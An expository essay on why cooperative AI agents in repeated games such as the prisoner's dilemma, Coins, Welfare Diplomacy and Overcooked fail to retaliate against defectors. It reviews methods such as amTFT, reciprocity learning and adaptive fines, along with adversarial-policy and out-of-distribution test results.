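# Unwilling or Unable? What It Shows When Cooperative Agents Fail to Retaliate

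## What a failure to retaliate could mean

In the study of repeated games, retaliation is any response that lowers a defector's payoff because it defected. Retaliation can help sustain cooperation among self-interested players, since a player who expects it has a reason not to defect. Researchers who train artificial agents to cooperate therefore want to know whether those agents would retaliate, and the obvious test is to pair them with a partner that defects.

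Suppose four agents have spent their whole training together in a shared orchard, each leaving enough fruit for the trees to recover. A researcher then replaces one of them with a scripted defector, a co-player programmed to strip the trees whatever the others do. The other three carry on as before. They may be unwilling to punish the defector, but there are other possible explanations. They may not have noticed the theft or worked out who is behind it, they may never have met anything like it, or they may have a good reason to hold back.

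Something close to this happened in *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), which adapted the board game Diplomacy so that its seven players earn points by holding territory without keeping armies. Language-model agents played six of the seats, and an exploiter program played the seventh. The exploiter played like the others until they had disarmed to ten units between them or three years had passed. Then it switched to a policy trained for conquest, and near the end it disarmed again to collect its points. A single exploiter was able to profit at the others' expense. The victims kept disarming beside aggressive neighbours and continued to attribute peaceful motives to the exploiter long after its attacks began.

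The exploitation games alone don't establish the authors' conclusion that their agents lack the "cooperative capability to punish defectors", though it may be true. An agent that mistakes an invasion for a friendly act has no reason to punish it, but might do so competently if it understood what was happening.

### The prisoner's dilemma and two ways of hitting back

Most of the ideas here are easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and score as follows.

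| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 3 each | you 0, partner 5 |
| You defect | you 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

In a single round, defecting always scores higher than cooperating (5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects), but two players who both defect get 1 each instead of 3. Over many rounds, steady cooperation is also better than taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5 per round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

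Repetition makes retaliation possible. The best-known retaliating strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Over a hundred rounds against a scripted defector, an agent that always cooperates scores 0 while the defector scores 500. Tit-for-tat loses the first round, defects in the other 99, and finishes with 99 points to the defector's 104.

Tit-for-tat retaliates by withdrawing cooperation, which usually spares the retaliator a loss, here one point a round. A sanction is a separate act that lowers the punisher's payoff and lowers the target's by more. *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) adds sanctions to the prisoner's dilemma by letting a cooperator give up *c* of its own payoff to impose a penalty *p* on a defecting neighbour, so punishing three defectors means giving up 3*c*. An agent might readily withdraw cooperation but never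 sanction, because only sanctioning requires it to give something up.

A single response can combine withdrawal with a sanction. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two players each pick a number, and a higher number takes profit from the other player. When the experimenters raised the opponent's number to 5.625, the language-model agent answered with 5.0. When they lowered it to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. By the payoff formula, the agent's most profitable reply to the betrayal was about 4.69, so going up that far was withdrawal. The further increase to 5.0 was a small sanction, because it reduced the agent's profit by about 0.1 and the opponent's by more.

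Agents that never retaliate incur losses themselves and can also teach their partners to exploit them. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), selfish learners paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it, while those paired with a version of tit-for-tat learned to cooperate.

### Why training can leave the response blank

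Many cooperative agents learn by self-play, training against copies of themselves. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) analyses a very simple case. The agent remembers only the last round, so it can face four situations: both players cooperated, both defected, only it defected, or only its partner did. For each situation, the agent stores an estimate of the future reward from each move, and it normally plays the move with the higher estimate. After each round, the algorithm (Q-learning) updates only the estimate for the situation the agent was in and the move it made.

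Suppose both copies cooperate in every round. Training keeps updating the entry for mutual cooperation, but the entries for "I cooperated and my partner defected" keep their initial values because the agent never experiences the results of retaliating or failing to retaliate. When it meets a scripted defector, those initial values determine its response. In a neural network, different situations share parameters, so training on other situations incidentally determines the response.

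An agent can also retaliate by accident. Bertrand and colleagues prove that copies which begin by always defecting, with suitably optimistic estimates, can arrive at a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. Pavlov therefore retaliates against a lone defection. But in the version of the proof without random exploration, the two copies always move alike, so a lone defection never occurs in training. The agent defects after one only because it started out as a defector and training never changed its response to that situation.

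Random exploration gives agents some experience of defection, but often not much. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examined 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents that set prices in a simulated market, where keeping prices high counts as cooperating and undercutting counts as defecting. As exploration faded during training, each pair settled into a narrow range of prices. Entries in the agents' Q-tables outside that range kept their initial values or were based on only a few samples. When the researchers froze the agents and swapped partners between pairs, an index of price coordination, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Each agent's policy worked with its training partner but carried over very little to other agents.

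### The links between a defection and a reply

To retaliate, an agent must first perceive the act, then attribute it to a co-player, have a response available, and finally value that response above the alternatives.

Perception is the easiest link to overlook because game theory usually takes it for granted. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) makes it explicit in its algorithms, where an agent enters the punishment phase only if it detects that the other agent has deviated. Attribution means deciding which co-player caused a bad outcome and whether they did so deliberately. Identifying the co-player is trivial with two players but not in the orchard, where an agent may see only that there is less fruit than yesterday.

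Whether an agent can retaliate depends partly on the game. Mukobi and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of their game, all players can disarm early and still deter attack, because the others would seize an attacker's territory. The proof fails if everyone disarms two years before the end, since the victims then have too little time to hit back. An observer can't infer anything about an agent's character from its failure to retaliate in that position.

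The four explanations for a failure to retaliate break the chain at different links. An agent with no willingness to retaliate reaches the last link but places no value on hitting back. Failed detection or attribution breaks one of the first two links. Out-of-distribution confusion, in which behaviour breaks down because the inputs are unlike those met in training, can break any link. The agent may misread the scene, or read it correctly but have no learned response to it. Rational forbearance also breaks the last link, but there the agent has compared its options and found that retaliating would do worse, given its beliefs and the payoffs. Whether holding back is rational in a particular case depends on factors such as how often partners defect by accident.

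### Four agents with the same record

Four toy agents make the difficulty plain. Each plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted defector.

| Agent | What happens inside it | Explanation | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacifist | Reads every move correctly and cooperates regardless | Absent willingness | Change what it values |
| Blindfolded | Runs tit-for-tat, but a faulty input always reports "partner cooperated" | Failed detection | Fix the input |
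| Novice | Learned only how to follow mutual cooperation; its untrained entries happen to favour cooperating | Out-of-distribution confusion | Train it with defectors |
| Patient | Believes the partner's controls will misfire for ten rounds, and that the partner will then cooperate for ninety more unless the agent has ever defected | Rational forbearance | None, unless the belief is false |

All four agents cooperate in all ten rounds and score 0, while the defector scores 50. The patient agent is giving up ten points now to protect two points per round later on, and the novice isn't weighing anything, but their moves are identical. Each agent produces this record with probability 1, so by Bayes' rule the record doesn't change the odds among them.

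Watching for longer helps only a little. In round eleven the patient agent finds that its belief was wrong and may start to defect, but the other three will keep cooperating even for a thousand rounds. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something, such as what the agent sees or whom it trained with, and check whether its behaviour changes.

### Why a raw punishment rate misleads

The opposite error is to see retaliation where there is none. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to gather apples in a grid world. Either agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other from play for a while. Firing earned no reward in itself, but removing the other agent left more apples for the shooter. Agents learned to fire often where apples grew back slowly and less often where they were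 plentiful. An observer who counted shots as punishment would rate the agents trained where apples were scarce as more willing to punish, even though they were shooting to compete for food.

The retaliation contrast corrects for this by subtracting a baseline:

retaliation contrast = P(punishing act | partner defected) − P(punishing act | partner cooperated)

Suppose one agent fires in 30% of cases after a defection and 30% after cooperation, while another fires in 10% and 1%. Judged by the raw rate after defection, the first agent looks three times as punitive. But the contrast between the two rates is zero for the first agent and nine percentage points for the second.

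The baseline has to be a cooperative move that surprises the agent as much as the defection does, or the contrast between the two will pick up a reaction to novelty. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one pricing agent to undercut for a single period, its rival cut its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, a pattern earlier researchers had read as learned punishment. But when they forced a price rise, which is a cooperative move, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs. The difference is about five percentage points. If they had compared the undercut only with undisturbed play, where prices don't move at all in 60% of pairs, the agents would have looked like near-perfect retaliators.

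This case is open to dispute. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a genuine punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed path, including upward ones, and they also rely on several other tests. The result comes from only one learning method. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that reward and punishment after forced deviations are much more stable than in the earlier Q-learning work. The same comparison could test whether those responses are specific to defection.

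A contrast of zero, for its part, does not explain itself. All four toy agents have one.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Researchers who evaluate AI systems distinguish what a system can do, its capability, from what it tends to do, its propensity or disposition (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*). *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a system would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable background conditions. For retaliation, the capability is being able to notice a defection, identify which agent defected and carry out a response when trying to do so. The disposition is what the agent tends to do with that capability when another agent defects.

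Tests can easily confuse capability with propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) warns that this happens when test situations vary in difficulty, and addresses this by using items so easy that a failure is unlikely to come from lack of ability. The paper also models the two differently. The chance of success rises steadily with a capability θ, as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *b* is the difficulty of the task and *a* sets how steep the curve is. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ)), up to a scaling factor, so that success is likely only when θ is between *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ. The second model fits retaliation well, because an agent that never retaliates gets exploited and one that retaliates for every accident gets into feuds.

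A claim about capability should also specify which system it covers and under what conditions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, count a system's settings, tools and computing budget among the background conditions of any result. For retaliation, the length of history an agent can see surely belongs on that list. An architecture may also be capable of something that no trained agent built on it does. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment rules by hand into the same kind of table that their agents used, and those rules correctly punished a five-period undercut. The table could therefore represent retaliation, but training had not produced it.

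The right fix depends on why the agent fails to retaliate. For the novice, the natural remedy is a wider range of training partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without telling them which one they faced. The agents learned to identify the opponent's strategy during play and switch to the best reply within a hundred-round episode. The same training would not help the blindfolded agent, because its input looks like cooperation whoever it plays against. Rewarding punishment more heavily could get the pacifist to retaliate, but it would lead an agent that can't tell which of its neighbours took the fruit to punish innocent ones.

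## Learned cooperators facing scripted defectors in grid games

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is a single, labelled move, but in grid games players defect through ordinary movement. In Coins, two players can only move up, down, left or right on a five-by-five board, where coins in their two colours appear from time to time. A player earns 1 point for walking onto any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. Stealing a coin from three squares away takes three steps, and the first two could also be the start of a walk somewhere else.

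In some games, even a completed action can't be clearly classed as cooperation or defection. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) used a game called CleanUp-Lite, where two agents pick apples that grow well only if somebody cleans a nearby river. An agent can defect by zapping the other out of play for a few rounds or by picking apples and never cleaning, so no single strategy counts as defection.

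### A tit-for-tat for games without labels

Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich proposed a way around this in their 2017 paper *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), combines learned and hand-written parts, and it taught selfish learners to cooperate.

The learned parts are two policies, that is, rules for choosing a move in any state of the game. Both come from self-play. In one training run each agent received only its own points, and the agents learned to grab every coin. In the other, each agent received the sum of both players' points, and they learned to collect only their own colour. The hand-written part decides which policy to use. In an actual game, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy and does the following at each step:

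1. It compares the partner's move with the move its cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place. If they match, it carries on.
2. If they differ, it simulates the game forward many times. Half the simulations start with the partner's actual move and half with the recommended one, and in all of them both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average score is the debit for that move.
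3. It adds the debit to a running total and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold *T*.
4. Once the total passes *T*, it plays the selfish policy for *k* turns, with *k* long enough that the partner loses more than it gained by a chosen margin. Then it clears the total and cooperates again.

The debit is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*\*), where *s* is the state of the board, *a* is the partner's move, *a*\* is the recommended move, and *Q* is the partner's expected future score if both players cooperate afterwards.

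Suppose the partner is standing next to a coin of the agent's colour, and the cooperative policy would step away. If the partner takes the coin instead, the debit is about 1. If the partner is heading for its own coin, two squares up and one to the left, and goes left first where the policy would go up first, the debit is about 0 because it arrives at the same time either way. A step towards the agent's coin also adds almost nothing, because the simulated partner becomes cooperative right after that step and walks away, so nearly all of the debit comes when the partner takes the coin.

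The debit measures what the partner gained, which can differ from what the agent lost. A partner scripted to harm the agent without gaining anything would accumulate no debit, and amTFT would keep cooperating with it.

### How amTFT and Grim fared

Lerer and Peysakhovich then played the agents against each other, using the trained selfish policy as the scripted defector. They also built a stricter agent called Grim, which switches permanently to the selfish policy the first time its partner makes a move that Grim's cooperative policy would not have made. The table gives each agent's average score in Coins.

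| Agent | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against its own kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 68 |
| Always defects | 109 | 2 | 2 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 2 |

The scores in the top two rows form a prisoner's dilemma (109 > 68 > 2 > −56). *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) also derives this ordering from the rules of the game. Against the defector, amTFT recovers 42 of the 58 points that the pure cooperator loses relative to mutual defection, and cuts the defector's score from 109 to 32. It still scores below mutual defection because it tries cooperation again after every punishment.

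Grim's score of 2 against the defector looks even better, and anyone who tested it only against defectors would rate it the best retaliator. But Grim also scores 109 against a pure cooperator, which ends up with −56, exactly what the cooperator gets against an outright defector. Grim must have started defecting against it almost at once. Two cooperators can take different routes to a coin, and one step left where Grim's policy would have gone up is enough to trigger punishment. Grim's retaliation contrast is close to zero, since it punishes cooperators about as much as defectors. amTFT avoids this by judging moves by their value, so it doesn't punish harmless detours.

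A more recent method by Morri and colleagues builds on this approach. Their agent also learns a cooperative and a defecting policy, but during play and without seeing the other player's rewards. It keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of the value it expected, and defects for a fixed number of steps when the total gets too high. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, a version that could only cooperate averaged 0.7, while the selfish learner it played against averaged 3.7. When the agent could switch to defection, the two players' combined score rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6.

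Their grid-game results are harder to interpret. In CleanUp-Lite, the version that could only cooperate attempted about 11,000 zaps during training with a copy of itself and about 31,000 with the selfish learner, though the second figure varied widely between runs. That version can't switch to punishing, so its zapping seems to have increased because its partner was different. The switching agent's roughly 60,000 zaps therefore can't all count as retaliation.

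### When the partner's acts are hidden

amTFT has to see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, dropped that requirement. In their game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side, swim across and mature. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperating means letting the young ones go. The only sign of a defection is that fewer mature fish arrive.

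The agent therefore uses its own score to decide how to play. It simulates many games between two cooperators and many in which it cooperates while the partner defects, and uses them to set a threshold for each point in the game. In the paper's example, the threshold is 95% of the way from an exploited cooperator's average score to the tenth percentile of scores when both players cooperate. The agent plays selfishly whenever its total score so far is below the threshold. A higher threshold catches defectors sooner, but it also makes the agent punish cooperative partners more often when its score is low because of bad luck with the fish. In Fishery, an agent using this rule soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it and kept cooperating with cooperators.

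The outcome-based agent failed in a version of the video game Pong when losses were made risky. In the original version, a player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2, so players cooperate by hitting the ball gently back and forth. Peysakhovich and Lerer measured safety as an agent's score against a defector minus what a defector would get in its place, so that 0 means no exploitation. The outcome-based agent scored −4.6 and amTFT −5.2, against −18.4 for a pure cooperator. In the risky version, the player who was scored on lost 20 points one time in ten instead of 2 points every time. The average loss was the same, but in games of 1,000 steps the outcome-based agent's safety fell to −12.2, and its partners now did better by defecting than by cooperating. amTFT, which works from expected rewards, scored −3.1.

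This comparison comes about as close as any in these experiments to isolating failed detection. The agent used the same cooperative and selfish policies in both versions of Pong and switched between them by the same kind of rule. Only the evidence was noisier in the risky version, so the agent retaliated too late. Someone who saw only the risky games might have attributed the losses to a forgiving disposition.

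### Learning what to reciprocate

Both methods rely on hand-written rules for switching. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead had agents learn to reciprocate. They trained selfish learners, called innovators, alongside imitators, which received an extra reward for treating others as the innovator did. This reward is −(*N*ᵢₘ − *N*ᵢₙ)², where *N*ᵢₘ and *N*ᵢₙ are running totals of how nice the imitator's and the innovator's moves were, with older moves counting for less.

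One version of the imitator used a hand-written measure of niceness, which in Coins was −1 for each stolen coin. The other learned its measure with a "niceness network", which estimates how much each of the innovator's moves changes the imitator's expected future reward. Since this network is separate from the one that chooses moves, Eccles and colleagues could check what the imitator had learned to detect without relying on its behaviour. Over 100 episodes of Coins, the network's average score was −0.35 when the innovator stole a coin, −0.004 when it took its own coin, and 0.007 when it took no coin. In the example they show, the network also gave lower scores to steps towards the imitator's coin. Its estimates are based on how the innovator actually plays, whereas amTFT's simulations assume that the partner will cooperate from the next step on.

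The imitator has to respond within an episode, because otherwise the innovator gets no feedback on its behaviour while it plays. In Cleanup, a five-player game about keeping a river clean, imitators that only copied the innovator's moves produced no more cooperation than selfish agents did, but imitators with the niceness reward got the innovator to clean.

In Coins, neither kind of imitator got its partner to cooperate as fully as amTFT had. Eccles and colleagues attribute this to amTFT's sharper switch between two distinct policies. The innovators were learners throughout, so the experiments show that reciprocity can change a partner that is able to learn, but they do not show how an imitator would treat a scripted defector.

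The niceness network gives poor estimates for moves that the innovator rarely makes, and Lerer and Peysakhovich had the same problem when they tried to replace amTFT's simulations with a learned *Q*. Two cooperative policies never steal coins, so training on their games gives no reliable estimate of what a theft is worth. The estimate became usable only after extra training in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves. A cooperator's learned detector can therefore be least accurate on the acts it is supposed to detect, which is one form of the wider problem of unfamiliar inputs.

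### Adding a fine

All these agents retaliate mainly by withdrawing cooperation. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) let their agents impose fines. In the experiments, an agent that imposed the full fine lost as many points as the agent it fined (1.1 in Coins, slightly more than an agent earns by stealing a coin).

Their method, APC, begins with a defection predictor, a network that takes in what the agent sees and what any other players are doing, and assigns a probability to each move the co-player could make. Training rewards the network for putting high probability on moves that would hurt the agent, with a bonus for spreading probability across moves. Tang and colleagues then freeze the network. The agent treats a co-player's move as a defection if the predictor gives it more than an even share of the probability (more than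 one in four, if there are four moves), and the penalty is proportional to that probability. In a public goods game, where players choose how much to contribute to a common pool, contributing nothing drew the full penalty, two levels of partial contribution drew 79% and 70% of it, and a full contribution drew none.

APC also changes how often it punishes. It divides the game into windows of time and counts a window as a failure if the co-player's defections did not fall. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of past windows that were failures. Against a co-player that always defects, every window after the first two is a failure, so the formula gives a probability that falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

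Tang and colleagues tested the two parts by training agents without one or the other. In one ablation they replaced the trained predictor with a randomly initialised network, and in the other they fixed the probability of punishing at 1. Agents of each type trained and played with others of the same type. The table gives the group's total reward in four grid games.

| Version | Coins | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
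| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Random predictor | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| Punishment probability fixed at 1 | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

With a random predictor, punishment no longer depended on whether the co-player had done any harm, so the agents learned nothing from it about cooperating. They were willing to punish, but they fined the wrong acts. An untrained network tends to give all moves similar probabilities, so any move just above the cut-off would draw nearly the full fine.

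Fixing the probability at 1 made almost no difference among agents that trained together, because they soon learned to avoid fines and left little to punish. It mattered when Tang and colleagues paired a trained agent with rule-based opponents in the public goods game and the stag hunt. The full APC agent at first punished the defector and a randomly moving opponent often, but spared the cooperator. As the fines failed to work, it punished less. The agent with the fixed probability kept punishing at a high rate, even though punishment is wasted on an opponent that can't respond.

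The timing of the measurement matters a good deal. Late in a game against a scripted defector, the full APC agent would hardly punish at all, so an experimenter could mistake it for an agent unwilling to retaliate. Data from the opening windows would correct that impression.

### What a training ablation can show

Weis and colleagues also used ablations, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma rather than on a grid. Their agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy within an episode. They spent half of their training episodes with another learning agent and half with simple opponents, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents trained on this mixture came to cooperate with each other.

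Weis and colleagues then trained new agents under two altered conditions. In one, they told the agent at the start of each episode what strategy a simple opponent was using, or that it was facing another learner. In the other, they removed the simple opponents, so the agent faced only another learner. Both conditions ended in mutual defection. They argue that an agent that adapts to its opponent during an episode can be extorted, meaning that the opponent can steer it into cooperating on unequal terms. When two learners try to extort each other, both end up cooperating more. An agent that already knows its opponent, or only ever meets one type, doesn't need to learn to adapt during play, so this process never starts.

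The second ablation has a minor confound. One of the two learning methods begins with pretraining on recorded games, and the researchers also replaced those recordings with random moves. The other method has no such pretraining, and its agents defected too, so the lack of varied opponents is probably enough to explain the result.

In these training ablations, the researchers changed the learning conditions, trained new agents and compared them with the originals. A test-time ablation instead removes an input or component from a trained agent while it plays, with no further learning. The two methods can give opposite results. Varied opponents were essential for learning to cooperate, but removing them from the training pool would not affect a trained agent, because its weights no longer change. Conversely, removing an input during play may make an agent fail even if a new agent could learn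 to manage without it.

A training ablation can show what an agent needs to learn a behaviour, but not which of its parts a trained agent uses. Weis and colleagues' ablated agents became defectors, so they aren't examples of cooperators that fail to retaliate. Tang and colleagues' random-predictor ablation shows that agents need a working detector to learn cooperation through fines, but not how a fully trained agent depends on that detector. Testing this would require replacing the detector after training and pairing the agent with a scripted defector.

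### A built-in retaliator and a replaceable detector

amTFT can serve as a positive control, a condition in which retaliation should appear if the test works. The experimenter puts it in the tested agent's place, against the same defector and for the same number of steps. If amTFT doesn't retaliate either, the game may be too short or the defections too hard to see, and the tested agent's restraint says little about its disposition. The control also has to face a cooperator, since Grim would pass the half of the test that involves a defector. For sanctions APC is the better choice, as long as the experimenter counts its fines from the beginning of the game.

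If amTFT retaliates, the game allows retaliation by an agent with amTFT's parts, but the tested agent may still lack one of them. Swapping the detector can help find out which. In amTFT, the experimenter could keep both policies and the switching rule and change only the source of the debit. With the debit stuck at zero, amTFT would cooperate through every theft, like the blindfolded agent. With a signal from the game for each stolen coin, it would detect every theft. If a tested agent starts to retaliate once it gets that signal, its own detection was at fault. If it understands the signal and still cooperates, the cause comes after detection, in the responses it has available or the value it places on them.

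Eccles and colleagues come close to this with two imitators that differ mainly in whether their measure of niceness is hand-written or learned. In Cleanup, the learned measure did almost as well as the hand-written one. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, the hand-written measure led to more cooperation, and sooner. Learning what to detect was evidently a larger part of the difficulty in Harvest than in Cleanup.

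*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) offers a clearer case, in an abstract game where agents either claim a shared resource or yield it. Cooperators trained in teams of six learned to contest a defector's claims. Savcı then tested the same policy in teams of 48 with a single defector, in the setting where contested claims wasted most of the resource. The defector took about 20 times its fair share, and the cooperators barely responded for roughly the first 30 of 100 steps. The policy held up well when the number of defectors grew in proportion to the team, so team size alone was not the problem. The policy relied on averages over the whole team, and one defector among 48 barely changes those averages.

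Savcı changed the network so that it received each agent's latest claim and could pick out the most suspicious agent instead of averaging. This cut the defector's take to about 7 times its fair share, so much of the original passivity was due to slow detection. Some exploitation would remain even with a very good detector, because the defector keeps whatever it took before the others reacted. The altered network also had to be trained separately, so this is still a comparison between two trained agents rather than a test of changing one part of a single trained agent.

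Swapping the detector at test time is easiest in agents like amTFT and APC, where it is a separate part. Many learned cooperators are single networks with no separate detector to replace. An experimenter can add a "your partner defected" signal to the input of such a network, but the network wasn't trained to interpret that signal, so continued cooperation doesn't rule out a detection failure.

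## Unfamiliar opponents and the masked-opponent test

A cooperator trained only with other cooperators may never have seen a theft, or a partner that looks and moves like a defector. If it fails to retaliate, it may be because the partner is unfamiliar. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) devised a test for this kind of failure, although the agents in their games were rivals.

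The games were contests between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner wins if it reaches a finish line, and otherwise a humanoid blocker wins. The runner had trained by self-play, against old versions of the blocker, for hundreds of millions of time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker, the adversary, to beat it, using less than 3% as many steps. The adversary never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without the two touching. The adversary wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

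A masked runner tests whether the adversarial blocker wins because of what the runner sees. It has the same policy as the ordinary runner, but its input for the blocker's position is fixed at a typical starting position. It still senses its own joints, speed and contacts. The table gives the share of games the blocker wins.

| | Normal runner | Masked runner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
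| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner beats the adversary 99% of the time, so the runner was always physically able to get past, and it fell because it could see the adversary. Masking doesn't simply make the runner better, since the runner does worse when masked against a normal blocker, which actually blocks. This is a test-time ablation, done without retraining the runner.

Unfamiliar behavior alone often did little harm. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling, though they won as many as 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. The adversary had trained for 20 million steps to disrupt one particular runner. A scripted defector has had no such training, so it is more like the random opponent, and an experimenter shouldn't assume that it confuses the agents it plays against.

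Agents trained for the same game also varied in how susceptible they were. In humanoid sumo, where falling over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than normal opponents did. A test of a cooperator should therefore include agents from several training runs.

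### Measuring unfamiliarity from the inside

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the victims' policy networks, 128 numbers at each time step. They fitted a statistical model to activations from games against a normal opponent, then used it to calculate the likelihood of activations from other games. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, later found a similar difference in teams of agents.

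But the agent's activations against the random opponent were only slightly more likely than those against the adversary, and the random opponent hardly ever won in most of these games. In humanoid sumo, even normal opponents from other training runs looked as unfamiliar as the random one. The measure picks up unusual activations whether or not the agent plays worse. It is also a problem for testing retaliation, because an agent that correctly registers being stolen from for the first time should have unusual activations too.

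Later detectors have had mixed results. A common one uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of numbers lies from its usual average, relative to its usual spread. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes an earlier method that applies it to a policy network's internal features. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports scores between 0.50 and 0.54 for Mahalanobis distance, where 0.5 is chance.

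Some changes are much easier to detect than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several detected corrupted observations well, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of the agent's actions were hard to detect. A defector that looks just like the usual partner mostly changes the effects of the agent's actions, so it may also be hard to detect.

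Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look instead for disagreement between agents' predictions of future score. Agents trained on a shared reward should predict about the same score, so if one predicts 100 and another 20, something is probably wrong. In most of the paper's experiments, starting from states with such a gap exposed more failures. In the orchard, an experimenter could compare the three original agents this way if they had trained on a shared reward. The comparison has to leave out the defector because there is good reason for its prediction to differ.

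### Go programs and soup kitchens

When a Go program loses a group of stones, nobody would attribute the loss to reluctance to fight. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won over 97% of games against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, running at superhuman settings. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses one move before the capture. These estimates show that KataGo misjudged the position, though its moves alone might look like indifference to the threat.

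Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed or broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. This kind of comparison is better suited to studying retaliation than a general score for unfamiliarity. An experimenter could show a cooperator two scenes that differ only in whether its partner takes a coin. If the activations stop differing before the layers that choose the move, the agent's choice can't depend on the theft. If they still differ at those layers, the network has encoded some difference between the scenes, though its choice may not depend on it.

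Training against a known attack gives limited protection. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions and never lost to the original adversary. After further training, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% back up to 92%. Changing the network's architecture didn't remove the weakness either, which left self-play as a likely cause. A cooperator that has learned to punish one scripted defector may likewise fail to punish a different one.

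Cooperative agents can fail even without an adversary. In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a reward for each soup they deliver. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report in *OvercookedV2* that when human players left plates on several counters, trained agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The agents still had every skill needed to make soup.

Gessler and colleagues then tested whether agents from separate training runs failed together because they had incompatible habits or because they led each other into unfamiliar states. They collected states from games between these agents and used them as starting points for new training. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it could not learn another agent's habits. The table gives average scores on the three kitchen layouts where separately trained agents had done badly together.

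| Layout | Own partner, before | Stranger, before | Own partner, after | Stranger, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

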